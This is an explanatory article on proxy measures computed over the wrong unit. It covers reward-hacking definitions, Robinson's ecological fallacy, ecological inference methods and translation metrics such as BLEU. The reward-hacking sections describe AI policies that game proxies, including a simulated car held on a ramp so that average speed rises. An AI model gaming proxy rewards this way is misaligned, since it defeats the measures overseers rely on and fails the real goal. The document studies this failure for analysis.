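# Proxy objectives computed at the wrong granularity

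## What granularity means for a proxy objective

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise or check because they cannot easily measure what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation service whose engineers use clicks and minutes watched because they cannot easily measure whether users are better off. AI developers also rely heavily on proxies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how they train language models to increase a reward built from human annotations, labels from other AI models or automatic checks.

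A proxy objective's granularity is the size of the unit over which it is computed. An error rate may cover a day or a year, and a reward may cover one word or a whole conversation. A proxy that measures the right thing can still fail if its unit does not match the one in which the behaviour or harm occurs. This mismatch is easy to miss because the quantity itself looks sensible.

US air pollution rules specify the granularity of their limits explicitly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles (PM2.5) on both an annual and a daily scale. The annual mean, averaged over three years, may not exceed 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre, and the 98th percentile of the 24-hour values, also averaged over three years, may not exceed 35. EPA's *NAAQS Table* lists the averaging time and the statistical form in separate columns from the pollutant. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National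 Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) explains that the annual limit is the main means of reducing risk across the population, and the daily limit adds protection against short peaks. A federal appeals court upheld the annual limit on 26 June 2026, according to Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*.

### The basic terms

Some of the terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions; for a chatbot, the policy is the trained model. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as a complete response or a finished task. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, and a policy's value is its average return. Reward hacking means raising the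 proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective.

In statistics, the support of a measurement is the exact unit it refers to. For maps, *Integrating Data Across Misaligned Spatial Units* (Zhukov, Byers and colleagues, 2023) defines support as the area, shape, size and orientation of the measurement. A county's crime rate and a state's crime rate have different supports, so they are different variables even though their names are similar. In a 2002 review, Carol Gotway and Linda Young point out that averaging over a new support creates a new variable with its own statistical properties (page reproduced in Paige, 2017, *Combining Incompatible Spatial Data*). Drawing conclusions about one support from data on another is called a change of support. Mining engineers face this problem when they judge whole blocks of rock from small samples.

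An aggregation rule is a function that turns values for small units into one value for a large unit. Sums, means, minimums and ratios are all aggregation rules, and the choice among them can determine which behaviour scores best. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three fixed policies in a toy environment. The rewards at each step stay the same, but the best policy depends on whether one takes their sum, mean or maximum. Tang and colleagues use this effect to train agents towards different goals by changing only the rule. The same effect means that anyone who uses a mean out of habit may favour a behaviour they did not intend.

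### Changes that leave the aggregate alone

Write x for the fine-grained behaviour: a list of daily error counts, say, or the score on each question of a test. Write A for the aggregation rule, and f for whatever happens afterwards, such as rescaling the result or comparing it with a target. The proxy is then

P = f(A(x)).

A change in behaviour from x to x′ is an invisible change if A(x) = A(x′). P then stays the same for every f, because f receives only the aggregate.

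Suppose an office logs its errors each day and reports the weekly mean. The first five errors in a day do no harm because staff catch them, and each further error that day does one unit of harm.

| Week | Errors each day | Weekly mean | Worst day | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Choppy | 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Spiked | 14, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

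A manager who reads only the weekly mean cannot tell these weeks apart, and so would miss a change from the even week to the spiked one, even though that change does nine units of harm.

The same thing happens with test scores for AI models. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a benchmark run twice, once as written and once under altered conditions. If one item gains 0.20 and another loses 0.20, the mean stays the same even though both scores changed. In one released dataset, which adds irrelevant context to benchmark questions, the median net change over 32 model-benchmark comparisons was 0.0068. The median of the average absolute change per item was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Reynolds treats this as evidence from one dataset, not as 32 independent confirmations, because the comparisons share items and some of the models are related.

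Reporting the change for each item would expose that cancellation, but it can still miss harm. Reynolds constructs a case in which ten of a hundred items carry a severe expected loss both before and after the alteration. None of the losses change, so every measure of change is zero. EPA's daily limit has a similar gap. A 98th percentile ignores how high the top two per cent of values go, so the air could get much worse on about seven days a year without changing the figure. Any rule that compresses x loses some information, and the loss matters only if that information bears on the harm.

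### When averaging is harmless

Suppose instead that the office has no staff to catch errors and each error does the same amount of harm, c. The total harm is then 14c in both the even week and the spiked week, and the manager can calculate it from the mean alone. Averaging causes no problem when harm is linear in x, that is, when a graph of harm against errors is a straight line.

The harm in the table follows a bent line, flat up to five errors a day and rising afterwards. Mathematicians call a curve that bends upwards convex. For a convex harm function h, Jensen's inequality holds:

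mean of h(x) ≥ h(mean of x).

If the harm curve h bends upwards, the average harm is at least as large as the harm of the average day. In the spiked week, the average harm is 9/7, or about 1.3 units a day, while the harm of the average day is h(2), which is zero. The two are always equal if h is a straight line, and the inequality reverses if h bends downwards.

Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, a review for conservation biologists, uses the informal name "the fallacy of the average" and gives the example of an animal whose body is at 21°C for twelve hours of night and 31°C for twelve hours of day, averaging 26°C. Its average metabolic rate is lower than it would be at a steady 26°C, because the curve relating metabolism to temperature is concave (bends downwards) in that range. To a first approximation, the gap between the two rates equals half the curvature of the function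 multiplied by the variance of the temperature. A gap therefore requires both variation inside the unit and curvature in the function. The choppy week in the table varies a lot, but only within the flat stretch below five, so it does no more harm than the even week.

Denny's more exact method is to calculate performance at each temperature and then average the results. For the office, this means computing the harm for each day before adding it up. The weekly figure reflects the spike only if the calculations are done in this order.

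Finer resolution often fixes a granularity error, but a proxy can also be too fine for the harm it stands in for. Denny points out that animals take hours or days to acclimatise, so an animal's performance at 26°C depends on whether it has just come from somewhere hotter or colder. Similarly, if the office's harm came from three bad days in a row, no calculation on single days would capture it, however fine, and the unit would have to be longer than a day.

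### Three kinds of error

A mismatch of units can do damage in at least three ways.

**Reading a relation at the wrong level** means taking a relation found among groups to hold among individuals, or the reverse. Statisticians call the inference from groups to individuals the ecological fallacy, and Robinson's 1950 study of US census data is the standard demonstration. Zhukov and colleagues treat it as one case of the change-of-support problem and trace it to the information lost in aggregation. The error can occur even when nobody is optimising for a target, because a person with accurate data and a correct calculation can still draw a conclusion about the wrong unit.

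**Exploiting the aggregate.** In this case, an optimiser, such as a training algorithm or an employee whose bonus depends on the number, is trying to improve the aggregate. It can make changes that do not affect the aggregate, or let a gain in one part offset a loss in another. This is reward hacking that exploits the aggregation rule.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under two reward functions, one of them the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

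J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves matters by one measure and worsens them by the other. The spiked week nearly meets this condition, since it ties with the even week on the mean and does worse on harm. Removing one error from the spiked week, so that the counts are 13, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, lowers its mean to about 1.86. It now scores better than the even week on the proxy but still does eight units of harm, which makes the pair hackable.

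A corollary in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* suggests that such reversals are hard to rule out. Over the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state and possibly some randomness, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that misses some of the true reward's distinctions between policies, but not all of them, must therefore reverse at least one. However, useful unhackable proxies do exist over finite sets of policies.

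The definition is strict, and its makers acknowledge that it is conservative. It concerns what could happen for some pair of policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability alone does not show whether the trained policy does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a baseline. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below its level under that policy. By this definition, the office's spiked week is reward hacking only if things were better before the staff began working to the mean. The pairwise definition seems better for working out what an aggregate permits, while the baseline definition seems better for judging what an optimiser did.

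Every aggregation rule sets how much each part counts. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, averages its results over six benchmarks that range from 289 to 2,653 examples. Each benchmark counts for one sixth, so an example in the smallest has very roughly nine times the influence of one in the largest. The paper states this choice openly and also reports a score that pools all the examples, which gives the larger benchmarks more weight. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, but it is a mistake to read the overall score as performance on a typical case without noticing which cases the weighting favours.

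The same problem occurs within individual benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) removed questions from overrepresented subdomains to balance the subdomains in each benchmark. Accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a general one.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to work out how unequal the true weights can be before equal ones do damage. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy just counts clean rooms. The count never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the count ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

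### The granularity test

One way to tell these errors from measuring the wrong thing is to keep the measured quantity, change only its resolution or aggregation rule, and see whether the error goes away. It does for the office, where replacing the weekly mean with the worst day's count gives the even week a score of 2 and the spiked week a score of 14. If the log had recorded misspellings while the harm came from wrong invoices, no hourly, daily or worst-case count of misspellings would have helped.

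*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a wrong-quantity failure of this second sort in an AI setting. Its proxy attaches a small reward to an instrumental goal, a stage worth reaching only because it leads to something else. A policy that maximises the average proxy reward then stays at that stage permanently. Splitting the average into moments would not fix this, because the reward for a single moment spent there is already wrong.

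The test needs a limit on which aggregation rules count. If any function of x is allowed, one can always write a rule that computes the harm directly, provided x contains enough information. A convincing pass uses an ordinary rule, such as a minimum, a percentile or a mean for each subgroup, that someone could have picked without knowing the answer beforehand.

Real cases often mix the two failures. Pan and colleagues trained a policy to control a car joining a simulated highway. The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway from slowing down. Average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because one car was stuck.

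Pan and colleagues class this as an "ontological" error, their term for a proxy that uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. Speed and travel time are closely related, though, and a rough calculation suggests that much of the error comes from the averaging. If ten cars each drive 6 km at 54 km/h, each trip takes 6.7 minutes. If nine of them instead drive at 60 km/h and the tenth at 6 km/h, the mean speed rises to 54.6 km/h, but the mean travel time also rises, to 11.4 minutes. Travel time is distance divided by speed, which is a convex function of speed, so Jensen's inequality applies again. The harmonic mean of the speeds, which is the number of cars divided by the sum of one over each speed, falls from 54 to about 32 km/h. Using it as the proxy removes the error, at least in this simplified version, without requiring any new measurements.

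In a contrasting example from the same paper, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The city measures the right quantity, but on a support that excludes the places where the harm occurs. Re-averaging the highway speeds won't show what happens on local streets, so the city has to put sensors there.

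## Robinson's census study of states and individuals

Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often wanted to learn about individuals but had data only for places. To study how women voted or who became delinquent, they correlated percentages for districts, counties or states and drew conclusions about the residents. W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) examined whether correlations across places could substitute for correlations across individuals.

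Robinson called a correlation between traits of persons an individual correlation, and one between percentages for groups an ecological correlation. The two could be compared directly using the 1930 US census, which counted illiteracy among people aged ten and over by race and by country of birth, as well as by state.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
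|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the state correlation has the same sign as the individual correlation but is about four times as large, and the division correlation is nearly five times as large. About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so race only weakly predicted whether a given person could read, even though a state's racial make-up strongly predicted its illiteracy rate. The correlations also grow as the areas get larger, and this dependence on how one draws the units matters a great deal in mining.

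For foreign birth, the correlation with illiteracy across states has the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. In Robinson's counts, 1.3 million of 13.2 million immigrants were illiterate, or 9.9%, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. A lack of English does not explain immigrants' higher rate, since the Census Bureau's *Estimates of Illiteracy, by States* defines illiteracy as being unable to read and write in English or any other language.

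In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the state correlation for foreign birth should be −0.46. This is still opposite in sign to the correlation for individuals.

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike wrote about the same error before Robinson, in a 1939 article. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer citing this article. Hubert and Wainer credit Selvin with naming the error the "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

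### Where immigrants settled

Robinson's paper does not explain the flip, but the usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. They went mainly to the industrial North and the Pacific coast, and few went to the South. In Robinson's counts, New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific had a combined illiteracy rate of 2.7%. Subtracting these four divisions from the national totals leaves a rate of 5.8% for the other five, which include the whole South.

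Two invented states of a million people each are enough to reproduce the pattern.

| | Foreign-born share | Immigrants illiterate | Natives illiterate | Everyone illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| State B | 2% | 12% | 8% | 8.1% |

Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in each state and in the two states combined, where 10.2% of immigrants and 4.9% of natives are illiterate. State A has more immigrants, and they raise its illiteracy rate, but the rate is still much lower than the other state's because State A's natives are so much more literate.

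### Splitting the correlation in two

The relation between the individual and group correlations is exact. Let X be 1 for a foreign-born person and 0 for a native, and let Y be 1 for an illiterate person and 0 for a literate one. A person's distance from the national mean of X is the distance from their state's mean plus the distance of that state's mean from the national mean. The same goes for Y. Multiply the two sums together and average over everyone in the country. The cross terms vanish, because distances from a state's own mean average to zero within that state. What remains is

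cov(X, Y) = covariance between states + covariance within states.

Now write η²ₓ (eta squared) for the share of the variance in X that lies between states, and η²ᵧ for the same share in Y. The standard deviation of the state means is then ηₓ times the overall standard deviation of X, and the standard deviation within states is √(1 − η²ₓ) times it. Dividing the equation above by the two overall standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations:

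r = r_B ηₓ ηᵧ + r_W √((1 − η²ₓ)(1 − η²ᵧ)).

Here r is the correlation over all individuals, r_B is the population-weighted correlation between state means, and r_W is the correlation within states. Robinson published the same relation, solved for r_B.

Suppose a tenth of the variance in each variable lies between states, the state means correlate at −0.5, and people within states correlate at 0.2. Then

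r = (−0.5)(0.1) + (0.2)(0.9) = −0.05 + 0.18 = 0.13.

These made-up inputs give results close to Robinson's actual correlations, −0.526 for states and 0.118 for individuals. The state correlation is large but gets a weight of only 0.1, because most of the variation in immigrant status and literacy is among people in the same state. Averaging by state removes that variation, and with it the within-state relation that mostly determines the individual correlation.

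Robinson also asked when the two correlations would be equal. This requires the within-state correlation to be at least as large as the overall one. Robinson thought the evidence ruled this out in practice, but the foreign-birth example in the same paper is a counterexample. If r is positive and r_B is negative, the identity forces r_W to be larger than r, as in the worked example (0.2 against 0.13). The main conclusion still holds, because the two correlations would be equal only if r_W took one exact value.

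The identity also covers Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. If r_B stays at −0.5 and the correlation is 0.2 inside every state, the pooled correlation turns negative once the between-state share of variance, still equal for both variables, passes two sevenths (about 29%). At a share of 40%, the pooled correlation is −0.08. An analyst who pooled everyone would then conclude that immigrants were less often illiterate, although the opposite held in each state.

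In Robinson's data, the correlation among pooled individuals has the same sign as the correlation among individuals within states, so that reversal does not occur. The sign differs only between individuals and state averages. Both puzzles come from the same between-state term, and Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, compare both to omitting a relevant variable from a regression. Here the omitted variable is the state, along with whatever made its natives more or less literate.

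### What the state totals leave open

Someone who has only group data can calculate r_B. With yes-or-no variables they can also calculate both values of η², since the national percentages determine the total variance, but they cannot calculate r_W. In the worked example, letting r_W range from −1 to 1 would allow an individual correlation anywhere from −0.95 to 0.85. This range narrows somewhat because each person either is or is not an immigrant, but seldom to a single value.

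Robinson made the point with two-by-two tables. Here are the counts for New England, in thousands, as they would look to someone who had only the totals:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | ? | ? | 244 |
| Literate | ? | ? | 6,458 |
| Total | 76 | 6,626 | 6,702 |

The illiterate residents could include none of the 76,000 Black residents or all of them, so the Black illiteracy rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The white rate has a much narrower range, from 2.5% to 3.7%, because at least 168,000 and at most 244,000 of the illiterate residents must be white. The true rates were 5.3% for Black residents and 3.6% for white residents.

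Duncan and Davis introduced this method of bounds in 1953. If a group makes up a share p of a place's population and the overall rate there is t, then the group's own rate lies between

max(0, (t − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, t/p).

The bounds need no assumptions, but they tend to be tight for large groups and useless for small ones, which are often the groups a study is about. In Duncan and Davis's own example, which Cho and Manski reproduce, between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women in Chicago in 1940 worked in domestic service, while the range for nonwhite women was 0 to 100%.

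Adding more places doesn't help by itself. Call the rates in the two groups a and b. Each place supplies one equation,

t = ap + b(1 − p),

and two new unknowns. Goodman pointed out in 1953 that the problem becomes solvable if a and b are the same everywhere, apart from random variation. This is the constancy assumption. The overall rate then falls on a straight line as p changes, and one reads off the two groups' rates where the line reaches p = 1 and p = 0. Goodman presented this as a demonstration of how much one would have to assume, and did not recommend it for general use.

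In Cho and Manski's illustration, one precinct has 500 voters, of whom 150 are Black and 300 vote Democratic. A second has 780 voters, of whom 350 are Black and 400 vote Democratic. If each race votes Democratic at the same rate in both precincts, that rate is about 19% for Black voters and 78% for white voters. The statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed an alternative, the neighbourhood model, to show how much the result depends on this assumption. Their model assumes that race makes no difference to voting within a precinct, so the Democratic vote is 60% for both groups in the first precinct and 51% for both in the second. Both solutions reproduce the totals exactly, so the data give no basis for choosing between a large racial difference and none.

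In 2005, a Washington State court heard an argument based on a version of the neighbourhood model. Challengers to the result of the 2004 election for governor had found illegal votes and argued that these would have split the same way as the other votes in their precincts. An expert witness compared this to working out one baseball player's batting average from the team's average. The judge rejected the argument as an ecological fallacy.

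Goodman's method fails on the two invented states, where the line through them implies that 8.7% of natives and −21% of immigrants are illiterate. The constancy assumption is false here because native illiteracy is 1% in one state and 8% in the other, and it is low where immigrants are common. Failures are usually harder to spot in real cases, since a wrong estimate can easily fall between 0 and 100%. A negative estimate also doesn't prove that an assumption is broken. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, point out that one can arise by chance when the line has to run far beyond the data.

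They also show that the method allows the groups' rates to vary from place to place, as long as the variation is unrelated to the groups' shares and to the size of the place. Their example of a violation is the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, and extending the line gives roughly the right answer, that Black voters did not support Wallace. In North Carolina the line slopes the other way. A survey put Wallace's support among Black voters in the former Confederate states at 0.3%, so the slope must come from white voters, who backed Wallace more heavily in counties with larger Black populations.

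One remedy is to compare only places that are alike in whatever drives the difference. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. This makes the assumption more believable, but the 1860 share predicts the modern Black share so closely that little variation is left to use for estimation.

### King's method and Freedman's criticism

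King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined the bounds with the regression. In each precinct, the totals confine the pair (a, b) to a line segment. King's basic model assumes that the pairs from all precincts cluster around a single peak, following a two-dimensional normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, and uses this to estimate where each precinct lies on its segment. The rates can therefore differ between precincts, but not arbitrarily, and the method can't produce a voting rate of −20%. King checked it against data with known answers, including voter registration by race in the South, and reported that it worked even where older methods failed. He concedes in the preface that no method will always be accurate, because the information about individuals is missing.

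Freedman and three colleagues disputed the title's claim in a 1998 review, *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*, reprinted in a collection of Freedman's papers (Collier, Sekhon and Stark, 2009). On the reviewers' test data, King's estimates were far from the truth, and the diagnostics meant to detect such errors were unreliable. Ordinary ecological regression gave similar estimates. The neighbourhood model, which nobody had proposed as a serious method, was more accurate than both.

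King's successes and Freedman's failures are compatible because a method can do well where its assumption roughly holds and badly elsewhere. A user who has only totals often can't tell whether it holds. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts that satisfied the assumptions, and Goodman's regression estimated one group's rate at 0.509 and King's method at 0.511, against a true 0.508. They then added a single precinct where that group was large and behaved differently. The true rate rose only to 0.53, but the regression missed it by more than 40 percentage points, and King's method was not much better.

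The errors can also be biased in one direction. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested methods on real voting data where they knew the right answers, and all the methods they tried tended to overestimate how far voters divided by race. Lawyers and experts use these methods in US Voting Rights Act cases, where the extent of racially polarised voting is one of the disputed issues.

Some later work returns to ranges. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows a group's rate to vary linearly with the make-up of the place, and derives bounds because the data can't identify a single value. It tests them on 8,430 datasets with known answers. Robinson's own material can now be used for this kind of test. *Foreign-born literacy in 1930* lists the foreign-born share, the overall illiteracy rate, and the true rates for immigrants and natives among white residents of each of the 48 states. Anyone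 can run a method on the first two columns and check its estimates against the others.

### The reverse error

Many researchers concluded from Robinson's study that they should trust only data on individuals. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted by Harvard Medical School, calls this an overinterpretation. Robinson showed that group correlations are poor substitutes for individual ones, but it doesn't follow that individual correlations can stand in for group ones. Someone who knew only that immigrants were more often illiterate might predict more illiteracy in states with more immigrants, and would be wrong. A forecaster could have made the same mistake in the 2004 US presidential election. George W. Bush won 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 and 36% of those with $15,000 or less, but he carried the fifteen poorest states and John Kerry carried nine of the eleven richest.

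The term "individualistic fallacy" can refer to this reverse error or to the broader mistake of studying individuals as if their surroundings had no effect on them. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief in epidemiology that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations between groups.

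*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census data with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal traits and of states together. The model included each person's race and nativity, and whether Jim Crow laws segregated schools in their state. Differences in who lived in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. Accounting for state also considerably weakened the individual associations of illiteracy with race and nativity. Illiteracy was higher in the Jim Crow states among both Black and white residents, and the effect was strongest for Black residents.

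So even Robinson's individual correlation of 0.203 partly reflected where people lived. It combined a gap in illiteracy between Black and white people living under the same laws with a second effect, that a large share of Black Americans lived where the schools were worst. Natives' chances of becoming literate depended heavily on their state, but Subramanian and colleagues found that illiteracy varied least between states among foreign-born whites. This fits the explanation of the sign flip if most immigrants had gone to school, or failed to, before they arrived.

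### Using the state correlation as a target

An official who sees that states with more immigrants have less illiteracy might make the foreign-born share a target. If State B, the invented state with 8.1% illiteracy, recruits 100,000 immigrants from State A, a tenth of them illiterate, its foreign-born share rises from 2% to 10.9%. Based on the line through the two states, illiteracy in State B would fall to 5.5%, but it rises to 8.3%. State A's rate falls from 2.8% to 2.0% because the people who left had a higher illiteracy rate than the state as a whole. The total number of illiterate people in the two states doesn't change.

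An official who used the correlation to decide whom to teach would do more direct harm, because they might conclude that immigrants read better than natives and leave immigrants out of a literacy programme. In the real 1930 figures, immigrants were 14% of the population aged ten and over but a third of those who were illiterate.

Both mistakes pass the granularity test. The official can keep the same two variables, compute their relation person by person within each state, and see that immigrants are more likely to need lessons and that recruiting them won't lower a state's illiteracy rate. But to decide whether to repeal a school segregation law, the official needs to compare states, while allowing for who lives in them. Everyone in a state lives under the same law, so comparing people within a state can't show its effect, except where the law affects one group more than another.

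## Translation metrics that rank systems well and sentences badly

Machine translation researchers face Robinson's problem, with systems in place of states and sentences in place of people. They want to know how good translations are, but human grading is slow and expensive, so they mostly use automatic metrics as proxies. The best known, BLEU (2002), counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translator's version (the reference), divides by the total number in the translation, and penalises translations that are too short. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) found BLEU in 341 of 345 recent translation papers.

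The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic translation metrics with human ratings every year. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) describes two ways to do this. A segment-level correlation pairs the human and metric scores of each translated segment, usually one sentence. A system-level correlation averages each system's human scores over the whole test set and pairs that average with the system's overall metric score. This reduces thousands of sentences to a dozen or so points, one for each system.

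For translation into English at WMT 2018, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across segments. Wei's examples from the previous year show how much BLEU can differ from human ratings on a single sentence. One system translated a Chinese sentence meaning "Lanzmann wrote" but left the name in Chinese characters. The output scored 0.707 out of 1 on BLEU because most of its few tokens matched the reference, but human raters put it far below average. A paraphrase about the closure of two factories scored 0.066, although the raters put it above average.

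### How averaging rescues a poor metric

The two WMT figures don't contradict each other, because averaging over many sentences removes most of a metric's random error. Suppose a metric's score for a sentence is the sentence's true quality plus a random error. If quality has a variance of 1, of which only 0.05 lies between systems, and the errors have a variance of 4, the metric's correlation with true quality across sentences is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging over 2,000 sentences cuts the error variance to 0.002, far below the 0.05 between systems, and the correlation across systems rises to about 0.98.

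Averaging over sentences cancels out a metric's errors only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the sentence, because an error shared by all of a system's sentences remains in the average. BLEU has not always met this condition. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, note that its correlation with human scores on English and German was low for most of 2006 to 2012. They suggest the reason was that the competition included strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores.

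### A few bad systems can carry the correlation

Even a metric with a high system-level correlation may be unreliable for the systems a researcher wants to compare. The WMT organisers noticed in 2019 that some metrics' correlations dropped, and sometimes turned negative, when they kept only the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that correlations computed on only four systems are unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. They found no consistent trend with quality, which counts against the explanation that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

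They then looked at outliers, systems much worse or better than the rest. For each language pair, they took the median human score and the median absolute deviation from it, multiplied by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They removed any system more than 2.5 of these units from the median. They used only human scores because a system with an odd combination of human and metric scores may be evidence that the metric is wrong.

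| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 2 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22 | 2 | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | 22 | 2 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 2 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 1 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with a reference translation, and YiSi-2 compares it with the source text. Across all 22 English–German systems, BLEU seems to match human scores almost as well as YiSi-1 does, and YiSi-2 looks usable. Without the two outlier systems, YiSi-2's scores have no relation to human scores.

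Suppose twenty systems have human and metric scores that are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two more systems score 10 points lower on both. The correlation over all 22 is 0.90. All of it comes from the gap between the two groups, just as differences between states accounted for Robinson's ecological correlations. A metric can therefore correlate highly with human scores if it gives very bad systems low scores, even if it can't rank the others.

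Dropping outliers isn't always right, though. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the one outlier too high, so removing it raises BLEU's correlation by hiding a mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

The trouble with close systems matters because researchers usually compare a new system with a slightly older one. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how large a metric difference has to be to be meaningful. A difference of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant in BLEU itself, but it takes a difference of 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human scores will also show a significant difference.

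### A ratio of averages or an average of ratios

BLEU also has an aggregation problem of its own. The usual corpus-level score adds up the matches in all sentences and divides by the total number of words. One can instead compute a score for each sentence and take the mean. In Cavalin and colleagues' simplified notation, where sentence i has wᵢ words and mᵢ matches, and there are n sentences,

corpus-level score = Σmᵢ / Σwᵢ, and sentence-averaged score = (1/n) Σ(mᵢ/wᵢ).

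The corpus-level score differs from the average of the sentence-level ratios because it is a ratio of averages, which weights each sentence by its length.

A test set has one sentence of 10 words and another of 40. System A matches 9 words in the short sentence and 12 in the long one, and System B matches 5 and 24. A ranks higher on the average of the sentence scores, with (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60 against (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, but B ranks higher on the corpus-level score, with 29/50 = 0.58 against 21/50 = 0.42. Weighting sentences by length, as the corpus-level score does, suits a long document in which every word matters equally, while weighting them equally suits a set of separate messages. Only 10 of the 345 papers that Cavalin and colleagues checked stated which weighting they had used.

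Cavalin and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal whether BLEU is averaged over sentences or computed over the whole corpus. On WMT 2023 data, they report that sentence-averaged BLEU had a correlation of 0.776 with one kind of human score, while corpus-level BLEU had a correlation of 0.425. With another kind of human score, the correlations were 0.729 and −0.006. They recommend that researchers stop using corpus-level scores.

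The size of this gap is hard to believe. Cavalin and colleagues also computed corpus-level BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the results. That average is still built from ratios of sums, so it should be close to the ordinary corpus-level score, but the two had means of 0.43 and 0.29 and a correlation of only 0.53. They also found that corpus-level scores on a full test set were about as informative as scores on a single sentence, which suggests a fault in the calculation rather than in the aggregation rule. Lavie and colleagues' 2025 results also cast doubt on the gap. BLEU's agreement with human rankings was 0.767 when they used corpus-level scores and 0.770 when they averaged over sentences, although the two figures come from slightly different measures of agreement. The arithmetic of the two-sentence example is sound, but the effect is probably much smaller on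 real test sets than Cavalin and colleagues report.

### Using a system-level metric to choose sentences

Developers also use metrics to build translation systems. They may keep only training examples that score well, or have a system produce several translations and output the one with the best score. Both uses require the metric to judge single translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls metric interference, where developers then evaluate the system with the same metric or a related one.

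Each small language model was trained on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by taking the top scorers on one of three metrics. On English–Chinese, each of the three filtered models scored highest on the metric used to select its data. Filtering also beat random selection on most metrics. For example, filtering with a metric called COMETKiwi raised COMETKiwi's own score from 67.8 to 73.0 and BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. So the improvement was probably real, but the scores could not be used to tell which filter was best.

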